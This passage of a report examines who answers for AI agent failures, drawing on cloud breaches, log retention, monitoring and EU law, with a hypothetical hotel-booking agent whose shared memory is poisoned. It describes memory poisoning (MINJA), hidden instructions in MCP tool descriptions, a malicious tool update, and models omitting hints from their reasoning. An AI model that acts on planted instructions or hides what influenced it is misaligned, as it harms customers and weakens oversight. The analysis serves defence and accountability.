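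Two of Snowflake's customers, Ticketmaster and the loan marketplace LendingTree, also remain in the case, according to Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025). LendingTree tried to move the claims against it into private arbitration under a clause in its terms of use. The judge refused because the company had not given the plaintiffs sufficient notice of the clause, according to Bloomberg Law's *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims* (2025).

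As in the Capital One case, these rulings test allegations and do not find fault. But they allow plaintiffs to pursue a supplier and its customers together and leave the division of blame for later, so plaintiffs don't have to guess at the outset which company failed in its share of the security duties.

Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that two defendants settled, Advance Auto Parts for $10 million and Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million. Both settlements received final approval in October 2025. Two months later, at the joint request of both sides, the US District Court for the District of Montana permanently dismissed the Advance Auto plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). It did the same with the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims. AT&T had also reached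 a settlement, which was still awaiting final approval in December 2025. The wider litigation was at the pretrial stage in August 2026, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) added another suit against AT&T.

### Suppliers and people they never dealt with

Amazon and Snowflake had no direct dealings with most of the people whose data the thieves took. Courts have let similar claims against other suppliers go forward. Inside Class Actions, a law blog, describes an October 2024 ruling on Accellion, which sold a file transfer product that allegedly had security flaws. The federal court in California asked whether Accellion had a special relationship with the people whose files went through the product, and considered four factors:

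- whether those people depended on the supplier;
- whether the supplier had control;
- whether the duty would extend to a limited group;
- whether the supplier benefited.

The court found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged all four. On dependence, it noted that they could not have protected themselves "through their own vigilance". On the size of the group, it was enough that the product carried particular people's data rather than everyone's, even if it would be hard to establish exactly who those people were.

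In 2020 a federal judge in Maryland let negligence claims proceed in part against Accenture, a consultancy that provided IT services for the hotel guest database at the centre of the Marriott breach. In July 2025 a Massachusetts judge allowed much of the litigation over MOVEit, another file transfer program, to continue against its maker, Progress Software, and companies that had relied on it. Together with the Amazon and Snowflake rulings, these cases suggest that a supplier often can't get a lawsuit dismissed early by saying that it never dealt with the victims. But these are five prominent cases under several states' laws, and they don't show how often suppliers lose at trial.

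The customers in the booking example could use the argument from Accellion, since they could not have found the false note however careful they were. Their argument about control would be strong against the travel company and weaker against the model provider, which could not delete the note.

### Who set the control, and who set its default?

A shared responsibility model assigns each setting to a party, but the Capital One and Snowflake breaches also depended on defaults that the provider had chosen. Snowflake's customers managed their users' sign-ins, but Snowflake had decided that a password alone was enough unless someone changed the setting. Capital One chose the firewall's access role, while Amazon had decided that its metadata service would by default answer requests that carried no token.

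A safe default matters most when many customers do nothing. Because the second factor was not required by default, each of the roughly 165 organisations that received a warning had to think of it, decide that it was worth the trouble and get its staff to enrol. A safe default would have protected them unless they chose to weaken it. The supplier sets the default once for everybody, and it usually understands the product better than its customers do. Rich Mogull, who founded a cloud security firm, told Krebs on Security that companies often leave the move to the cloud to software developers with less security training than the job requires.

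A safe default also makes it easier to establish who was at fault. A customer can plausibly say that nobody there knew about a security setting that was off from the start. But if an administrator turned it off, someone made that decision, and the log may have the date. The blame for leaving accounts exposed then falls more clearly on the customer, so safe defaults should appeal to suppliers too.

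The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) argues, roughly, that customers should understand and use the controls they have. It also says vendors should make the easiest way to use a sensitive service a safe one, and should design sign-ins on the assumption that some users will fail to set up a second factor. The Alliance, an industry body, thus treats customers' neglect as something a vendor can foresee.

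Defaults have limits, though, because customers can change them. Capital One's role was too broad because the bank had granted it too many permissions, and a narrower default would not have stopped somebody from adding them later. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025 attackers increasingly entered through software that customers manage, and it cites unpatched applications and overly permissive firewall rules. Google has an interest in that finding, since the same report describes Google's own infrastructure as secure. Yet Google also speaks of "shared fate" in cloud security, which suggests that a supplier has a stake in how its customers fare, beyond listing their duties.

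Changing a default is harder once customers depend on it. Amazon kept its old metadata service alive because customers had built software around it, and Snowflake repeatedly moved its deadline while customers converted their older connections. A sudden change could have stopped a customer's business systems overnight, so neither delay was simply neglect. But both show why a supplier should choose the safe setting at launch, when there is little to break. Many agent software products are still at that stage.

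### The cloud model applied to AI

Microsoft and Amazon have both adapted their rules for dividing security duties with customers to cover AI. Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. A customer that runs its own model on rented computers is responsible for most of this. With a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Microsoft is responsible for the platform and much of the application, while the customer still decides who may use it and which company data they can reach.

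That last task is harder than it sounds. Suppose an employer has for years left a salary folder open to all staff, and nobody has noticed because it is hard to find. Once an assistant can search everything its user is allowed to open, an employee who asks about pay may get the figures. The employer set the permission, but the supplier built the search that makes the folder easy to find. As at Capital One, the overly broad permission does no harm until another part of the system makes it easy to use.

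Amazon first sorted uses of generative AI by how much the customer builds, from using a public chatbot to training its own model. The more a customer builds, the more of the security work it takes on. Amazon later added a scale for agents based on autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent cannot change anything. At the next, it needs a person's approval for each change. Above that, it acts alone once a person has started it, and at the highest level it starts work on its own initiative. Safeguards are supposed to increase with each level.

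Measuring autonomy is useful because an agent that can pay for a hotel needs closer oversight than one that only lists prices. But a level on the scale describes only the agent, not the parties around it. The travel company's agent acts alone below each customer's payment limit, so it sits towards the upper end. The company can conclude from this that it needs strong safeguards, but not whether the model provider or the listing service should supply any of them.

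### Settings that depend on the model

The analogy with cloud security works better for agent settings that take effect through ordinary code, as cloud permissions do. Other settings are instructions, which work only as far as the model follows them. The booking agent has both kinds.

| Setting | Who can change it | Who chooses its default | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payment without confirmation | Customer | Travel company | Code that blocks larger payments |
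| Whether customers share one memory | Travel company | Travel company, or the maker of any memory software it bought | Code that keeps customers' notes apart |
| Which tools the agent can use | Travel company | Travel company, or the maker of any agent software it bought | Code that refuses other tool calls |
| "Treat hotel listings as information, never as advice" | Travel company | Travel company | The model's response to the instruction |
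| Training to resist planted instructions | Model provider | Model provider | The model's response to each new text |

The lessons from cloud breaches apply almost unchanged to the payment limit, the shared memory and the list of tools. One party can inspect and test each setting, whichever model the agent uses. The argument about defaults applies too. A firm selling memory software that pooled all customers' notes by default would be in much the same position as Snowflake with its optional second factor. If the travel company had kept each customer's notes separate, the seller's line could not have spread from one customer's session to 200 bookings.

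The analogy is much weaker for the instruction about hotel listings. Suppose the travel company tests the instruction on 1,000 listings with planted advice, and the agent follows the advice in five. The model provider then releases a new version that is better at most tasks but follows the advice in 60 of the same listings. The travel company has not changed its instruction. The provider may never have tested the model with that instruction, and may have good evidence that the new version is safer on average. The agent is now twelve times as likely to follow the planted advice, even though each company has taken care of its own part.

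An auditor at Capital One could have seen that the firewall's role was too broad by reading it, without knowing anything about Amazon's hardware. An agent's instruction doesn't have a fixed effect, so inspecting the model and the configuration separately can't reveal a problem that arises from their combination. Someone has to test the instruction with the model, the tools and the kind of text the agent will read, and repeat the tests when any of these changes. A list that assigns the model to one company and the configuration to another can leave out the job of testing them together.

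The travel company is best placed to run those tests, because it can put its own configuration and the rented model together. But it needs the provider to give advance notice of model changes and keep the old version available while it tests the new one. Snowflake's customers also needed notice and time to adapt during its transition, but they knew which sign-ins would stop working, whereas a firm whose agent gets a new model may not know what to look for.

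Data is also a more awkward category for agents than it was for the cloud. Cloud customers are responsible for the data they store, which makes sense as long as a stored file does nothing by itself. But the seller's line changed what the agent did. If "the customer is responsible for its data" means that the travel company answers for whatever any seller's text makes the agent do, the company has a much larger duty under the same wording than a cloud customer had.

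Cloud companies usually divide their lists of security duties between a supplier and a customer, but the booking agent depends on several more parties. Even in conventional software, a connection between services can carry a breach from one company to another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves used the sales tool Drift to reach data that Drift's customers kept with Salesforce. A list that divided duties only between the travel company and the model provider would not cover the seller's text at the moment it entered the system.

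Finally, the cloud lists deal mainly with keeping intruders out, but an agent can do damage without an intruder. It may misread "a week in May" and book the wrong dates even when every password is safe and every permission is correct. A second authentication factor wouldn't help, because the agent is supposed to have access to the account. Someone has to judge whether the booking matches what the customer asked for, and lists of security duties contain nothing closely equivalent to that task.

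## Who can check what an agent did when another company holds the logs?

To judge whether an agent booked the right hotel, someone needs a record of what it read, decided and did, and often another company holds that record. US government departments had this problem with email in 2023, when intruders read messages on Microsoft's servers and most of the victims had no log that would have shown the intrusion.

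### The log that cost extra

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group linked to the Chinese government obtained one of the keys Microsoft used to sign the tokens that let people into their accounts. With the key and a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the group could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

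The State Department's security staff detected the intrusion; Microsoft did not. The staff saw anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the next day they received alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought.

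Finding the intruders took experienced staff as well as the licence. The Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail. The State Department's staff had three years' experience with unusual mailbox access and knew which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes. Earlier alerts had been harmless, and these could have been too, but the staff investigated them.

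Microsoft then switched on the detailed log for the other victims, but it had never collected the earlier data for customers without the licence. It first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. The department asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's account and got only part of what it needed for a full assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the premium log too. Victims without the log had to rely on Microsoft's account, even though the intruders had used Microsoft's own key.

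Microsoft also had gaps in its own records and could not establish how or when the group had stolen the key. The Board also heard that, because standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days, the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft had published.

The Board wrote that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs. It recommended a minimum standard under which cloud companies would log every access to a customer's business data, let the customer read the logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months by default. The standard would also cover access by the cloud company itself, which otherwise only the company could see.

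Microsoft had already started to change its policy. In July 2023, it promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. It also raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft said the first eleven logs became generally available that November, and the Exchange logs followed in a later batch, initially as a preview. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, later announced that federal agencies would get the expanded logs whatever their licence, and that Microsoft would switch them on automatically. Microsoft said customers still needed a paid add-on to choose retention periods of three years or more.

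### Which records does an agent leave?

An agent produces more kinds of records than a mailbox does, and more companies hold them. The table covers a firm that, like the travel company, runs its own agent software on a rented model.

| Record | Deploying firm | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Has both, and decides whether to store them | Has both during the call; afterwards keeps them for a limited time or not at all |
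| Model reasoning | Often gets only a summary or an encrypted copy | Generates the full text |
| Tool calls and results | Has both for tools that its software runs | Has the calls its model requested, and any results that the software sent back to the model |
| Memory changes | Has them if its database keeps earlier versions | Has only the notes that pass through a call |
| Approvals | Has the customer's limits, and each request and answer | Usually has none |

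Tool providers keep their own records of the requests they receive, while the customer has little more than a confirmation email and a card statement. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, points out that a human supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call or at an outside service. It adds that another party may control the logs the supervisor needs.

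Model providers don't keep prompts and replies for long. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain API conversations by default, except with its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Another Anthropic page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, gives deletion within 30 days as the standard for all API users. A firm that depends on these records should therefore check its contract.

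Retention also varies with the product. Firms decide when to delete Managed Agents transcripts. Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' own machines for six years by default if the organisation uses its Compliance API, a tool for monitoring staff use. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. When a firm buys the strongest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the 30 days of data stay with Amazon or Google. Anthropic's retention rules do not cover data that outside tools process.

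Firms can fetch a managed agent's history, and they can also use an export feature, still in testing, to send records of a model's activity to a service of their choice. After delivery, that service's rules on access and retention apply. A firm that runs its own agent software doesn't need an export for most purposes, as long as it saves the prompts and replies that pass through its code.

The providers keep logs mainly for their own purposes. They flag sessions to catch people who misuse the model, and a note recommending prepaid hotel rates doesn't look like misuse. So the 200 bad bookings probably would not have triggered the longer retention that applies to flagged sessions.

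These exports go to whoever holds the business account, and end users have no access to them. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A customer of the travel company could use this right to obtain her own request and booking. But the false note that caused her loss was about hotels, so it probably would not count as her personal data.

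### Reasoning that the firm cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it withheld the raw text from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason. With the Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic began to return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software could pass back to the model in the next call. A customer can therefore keep a complete log but be unable to read part of it.

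People who manage AI in large companies want to see this reasoning. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. About three quarters of the executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents. The interviewees often valued a record of reasoning steps and tool calls above a plain log of inputs and outputs, because it helped them find the cause of an error. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. Their survey did not test whether such records prevent harm.

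Even a model's full reasoning may leave out what influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had relied on one. The text a model received and the tool calls it returned are firmer evidence, because they show what information it had and what it tried to do. For the bad bookings, the reasoning might show whether the model took the seller's line as a fact or as an instruction. An investigator could answer most other questions without it, so a missing history of the memory would be a bigger obstacle than hidden reasoning.

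### When the provider keeps nothing

Some businesses sign zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing a request. These agreements appeal to firms whose prompts contain medical records or clients' secrets. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company's staff cannot review their content. Under similar agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator might therefore learn that a classifier found nothing wrong with a call but be unable to read the call.

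Zero retention also makes it harder for providers to detect misuse. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations. Anthropic logs each time an approved reviewer opens one, and the reviewer cannot alter the log.

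OpenAI instead kept zero retention for its frontier models. In August 2026, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find risks across several interactions while remaining compatible with zero-retention agreements. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system does not apply to consumer ChatGPT plans.

In September 2026, Anthropic offered businesses another arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the data Anthropic uses to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer controls the data but also has to employ people to handle the alerts. A bank with a security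 team can do that, but a small travel company may have nobody to read them.

If the travel company has a zero retention agreement, its own log may be the only full copy of what the model received and returned. The agreement doesn't hinder an investigation as long as the company keeps that log. If it deletes its copy too, neither company can check the other's account of what happened.

### The case for deleting logs

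An agent's log can reveal private details. The travel company's log would show where its customers sleep, when their homes are empty and whatever the agent read in their mailboxes. A thief could steal the log, as thieves stole data from Snowflake's customers, and a court could order the company to keep it for a dispute that doesn't involve the travelers.

In 2025, a court order stopped OpenAI from erasing chats that its users had deleted, which it normally did within 30 days. The New York Times had sued the company for using its articles to train models, and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to business customers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface without a zero retention agreement.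 OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, although OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already preserved.

The preservation order didn't affect customers with zero retention agreements because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. That is a strong practical argument for never storing conversations, since a court can override a promise to delete them after 30 days. But the newspaper reasonably feared that users who had obtained its articles through ChatGPT would be especially likely to delete their chats, and the evidence with them. Customers who have lost money through an agent could raise the same concern about a company that deletes its logs quickly.

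Jenkins and colleagues call this conflict a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake must leave an audit trail, and that trail may contain intimate details about patients. The researchers suggest studying how to give different people access to different layers of a log, and how to set separate retention periods for routine conversations and for evidence that a regulator would need. These proposals came from a workshop, where nobody tested them.

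The booking case suggests that the conflict is sometimes smaller than it looks. The most useful record would be the history of the shared memory, with each note's date and session identifier. Because that history would consist mostly of remarks about hotels, the travel company could keep it for a year and delete the text of customers' emails after a few weeks.

### The AI Act ties retention to control

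The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and allow monitoring once the systems are in use.

The Act then requires both the "provider" (Article 19) and the "deployer" (Article 26(6)) to keep the system's automatically generated logs. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. But each has this duty only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

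That limit is sensible, since an employer cannot preserve records on somebody else's server, but it makes a company's duty depend on how it sets up its systems. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agent sold and hosted by a software company. The software company holds the logs, so it has to keep them for six months. The employer has no logs to keep, and Article 26(6) does not entitle it to see the software company's copy. That right would have to come from its contract or another part of the Act.

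Now suppose the software company rents its model. The model provider receives every application the agent reads, but under the Act it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system, so Articles 19 and 26(6) don't stop it from deleting its records after 30 days. If the software company never saved the full prompts, they may no longer exist when an applicant asks two months later why the agent rejected her, even though the software company and the deployer kept every log the two articles required. Those articles only preserve logs the system has generated, so much depends on which events the software company chose to record under Article 12.

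A hotel-booking agent is not normally a high-risk system, so the travel company would have no duty under these articles to keep logs.

### Who is supposed to look?

A company can keep a log that no one reads. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines the wider problem of monitoring. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities. It defines six kinds of monitoring, ranging from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its effects on society.

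Fragmented logs were one of the barriers they recorded. When parts of an AI system run in different places, someone has to collect the logs and match them up, which is particularly difficult when many agents communicate. Participants also complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring", meaning that people who want to check a system often lack data that others have. In an experiment cited by Rao and colleagues, several teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

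A company's activity logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and its contractual privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. Either restriction could force a model provider to withhold logs even if it wanted to help the travel company's customers.

Rao and colleagues found no consensus on who should do the monitoring. Workshop participants asked who is responsible for it, who has to fix the problems it reveals, and how to avoid leaving the work to end users. The workshops gathered opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails because a log is missing.

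### Reconstructing the 200 bookings

Suppose the agent saved the seller's line on 2 March and made the first bad booking on 30 March, and the travel company noticed the pattern of complaints on 27 April. An investigator would start with one of the bookings and work backwards.

The full prompt for that booking would show the false note among the model's instructions. The travel company has a copy if its software saved whole prompts. Many firms may not save them, because most of the text repeats from call to call. A model provider that keeps prompts for 30 days would also have a copy. On 27 April, its records would go back to 28 March and include every bad booking.

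The investigator needs the memory's history to find out where the note came from, and only the travel company could have it. If the company's database stores only the current text of each note, nobody can easily tell which session wrote this one. If it also stores the date and session, the investigator can look for the call on 2 March in which the model asked to save the line. The model provider's copy of that call expired on 1 April, nearly four weeks before anyone went looking, so only the travel company's log could still contain the listing as the agent received it, alongside the model's request to save the line.

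The listing service could identify the seller's account and the date the line appeared. It has no contract with the customers and may owe the seller confidentiality, so it might not release the seller's details without a court order. The travel company may be entitled to some of this information if its contract with the listing service includes audit rights.

Records of the customers' payment limits would show why no confirmation request appeared. The travel company also holds those records, although the customers' card statements independently confirm the payments.

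The customers would depend for most of their evidence on the company they are most likely to sue, much as the Commerce Department depended on Microsoft. The company could lose its records, or even alter them undetected unless it had used a technique that reveals changes. The model provider's copy would be a valuable check on the travel company's account of the bookings, but the customers or a regulator would need to get the provider to preserve it almost at once. The record of the first bad booking would expire on 29 April, two days after the travel company noticed the pattern.

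## Who answers for an agent's memory, tools and access rights?

The false note about prepaid rates passed through three parts of the runtime that companies tend to set up once and leave alone. A connection to the listing service brought in the seller's line, the shared memory stored it, and the customers' payment permissions let the agent act on it. A party that answers for one of these parts should be able to inspect, correct and withdraw it, but often different parties hold those abilities.

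### Memory that outlasts the session

An agent with memory can save false information it reads and act on it weeks later for a different customer, whereas a chatbot usually gives only one bad answer. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when someone plants the false information deliberately. The saved note often doesn't show where the information came from, so a claim from a seller's advertising can later appear in the agent's prompt as if it were established fact.

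*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold. Only six deal with memory attacks that carry over from one session to another. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for these attacks, so a firm choosing memory software has little basis for comparing how well products resist them.

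One of those six papers describes MINJA, an attack from 2025. In the paper's experiments, the agent saved exchanges in a memory that all users shared. The attacker could not open this memory and could only ask the agent questions, as any user can. The researchers tried the attack on agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, and Chu puts the success rate for planting entries at 98.2%. The planted entries produced the attacker's intended result in roughly three-quarters of cases. In the medical test, a question about one patient could lead the agent to another patient's data.

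The original attack's conditions favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on a medical-records agent whose memory already contained genuine entries, and the attack worked far less often. The paper also tested filters that score entries for trustworthiness, and found that a strict filter could reject nearly everything while a lenient one let bad entries through. Somebody therefore still has to decide what the memory should contain.

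In the booking case, the travel company controls the memory and is responsible for correcting it. That takes more than deleting one note. Once the agent has booked a prepaid room because of that note, it may save a second note that the customer prefers prepaid rates. If an employee deletes the first note, the second remains unless the database records which notes led to which.

Safeguards elsewhere may not help much. Chu divides an agent into seven layers and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. A payment limit, for instance, checks the amount, not the note. Real attacks are not always confined to one layer, though. The false note passed through the model each time the software loaded it, so the model provider had some chance of catching it, but the travel company could hardly rely on that instead of checking its own database.

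### Controllers, processors and notes nobody planned

If an agent's memory contains information about identifiable people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already assigns duties over it. The party that decides why and how to use the personal data is the controller. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. The contract between them must require the processor to help the controller respond to people's requests about their data, and to delete or return the data when the service ends. Parties that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, but people can exercise their rights against any of them.

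Suppose the agent wrongly notes that a customer uses a wheelchair. The travel company is the controller, and the business hosting its database is a processor. The customer can ask the travel company to correct the note, and the company can't send her to the host instead.

The model provider's role is harder to determine, because the law assigns roles separately for each operation. In its 2019 *Fashion ID* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By similar reasoning, a model provider could be the travel company's processor while it answers a prompt, and a controller if it then keeps the prompt to look for misuse under its own rules. Both companies would then be controllers of the same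 sentence about a wheelchair, though the customer might have heard of only the travel company.

Nobody at the travel company decided to record the wheelchair either. The model output a request to save the note, and the software carried it out. The company is probably still the controller, since it chose to give the agent a memory and decided what the memory was for. But a controller must have a legal ground for holding personal data, keep it accurate and hold no more than it needs, with stricter conditions for health data. A company can address these requirements before it collects anything if its database has fixed fields, but when the agent saves notes in free text, the company has to read them to find out what it holds.

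Access to a mailbox makes this worse, because the agent may save a remark about the customer's sister, who is coming along to Lisbon and has never dealt with the travel company. She has the same right to correction as the customer but no reason to suspect that the agent has stored anything about her.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who runs OpenClaw at home and lets it keep notes on friends may have none of a controller's duties, even though the notes could be just as wrong.

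### Tools that change after approval

Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted. A tool provider, or anyone else, can write an MCP server, which is a program that gives agents access to a service. When the agent software connects, the server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the format for requests. The software adds this list to the prompt, and the model picks a tool based on its description.

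The description therefore affects the model before the agent uses the tool. Chu warns that an agent may not be able to tell a malicious server from a legitimate one, and that hidden instructions in a tool's description can make the agent give away data.

Vetting is patchy. A model provider may review the connections it lists in its own directory, and a company's administrator may restrict what staff can add. The MCP project's public registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, establishes who published a server but leaves scanning the code to others. Responsibility can also fall to whoever builds the agent. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that one commercial platform imposed few limits on custom tools because it expected its users to add the safeguards. Apart from the AI Act's rules for suppliers to high-risk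 systems, the travel company would mostly have to rely on its own checks and contracts.

Even a careful check covers a tool only as it was that day. A server can send a notice when its list of tools changes, and the agent software then determines whether a person is asked for approval again. If the provider changes how a tool works but not its description, the server may have nothing to report.

In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported a harmful update to postmark-mcp, a program that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. An outside developer, not Postmark, had published the program. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next one silently copied every email to an address outside the user's company. A firm that had inspected an early version and allowed automatic updates would have run the harmful version without inspecting it. After the program disappeared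 from the public directory, installed copies kept working until users removed them.

A firm can guard against this by fixing the version it installs and reviewing each update. It can't do so with a tool that runs on the provider's computers, as the hotel search does, because the provider can replace the program at any time. In the booking case, though, the program never changed. The travel company had approved a search service whose results sellers rewrite every day, so even a perfect review of the connection would have missed the seller's line.

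### How one supplier's tokens opened hundreds of accounts

Drift was a chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. To look up customers and record conversations, it needed access to each client's account at Salesforce, where businesses keep their customer records. An administrator approved the connection once, and Salesforce issued tokens that let Drift enter the account from then on without a password. Anyone who took the tokens could enter the same way, so a second authentication factor, which would have hindered the thieves with stolen Snowflake passwords, offered no protection.

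Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and later published the findings. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connections.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for Google, reported that the thefts from Salesforce accounts took place between 8 and 18 August. The thieves exported large numbers of records and searched them for more secrets, such as Amazon access keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

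That turned out to be too narrow. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift as compromised. It estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations.

Three parties could have cut off a stolen Salesforce token, but they knew different things.

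| Party | What it could withdraw | What it was placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | All of Drift's connections, by revoking tokens or shutting Drift down | An intruder in its own code store and cloud systems |
| Salesforce | Drift's access to every Salesforce account | Unusual exports through one app across many customers |
| Each customer | Drift's access to its own account | Unusual exports from its own account |

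The customers could see the least. Cloudflare said it learned on 23 August, three days after the tokens had stopped working, that it was one of the victims. Its administrators could have disconnected Drift at any time, but nobody had given them a reason to. Salesloft was the only one of the three that could have discovered the intruder before the thefts from Salesforce began.

Customers can still limit what a stolen token will do, even without knowing about the theft. Okta, which sells sign-in software, reported that someone had tried to use its stolen token and failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses.

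Revoking the tokens also did not invalidate the copied secrets. Cloudflare searched the copied text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for choosing the tool, though the intrusion began in a supplier's systems that Cloudflare could not inspect.

The Drift theft exposed hundreds of businesses because one supplier, Salesloft, held working tokens for all of them, not because a model misbehaved. Agents give suppliers more reasons to collect tokens. The travel company stores them for its customers' mailboxes and cards, so it would be in Salesloft's position if someone broke in.

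### When the user agrees and the website objects

A customer can let an agent use her account, but the company that hosts the account may object. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when Amazon asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

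On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, regardless of what its users had allowed. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

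The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. At the appeal hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. On 4 August the three judges, including Tung, decided that it is the user who accesses the computers, and lifted the injunction.

The judges relied on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant cannot be that person because it is a tool.

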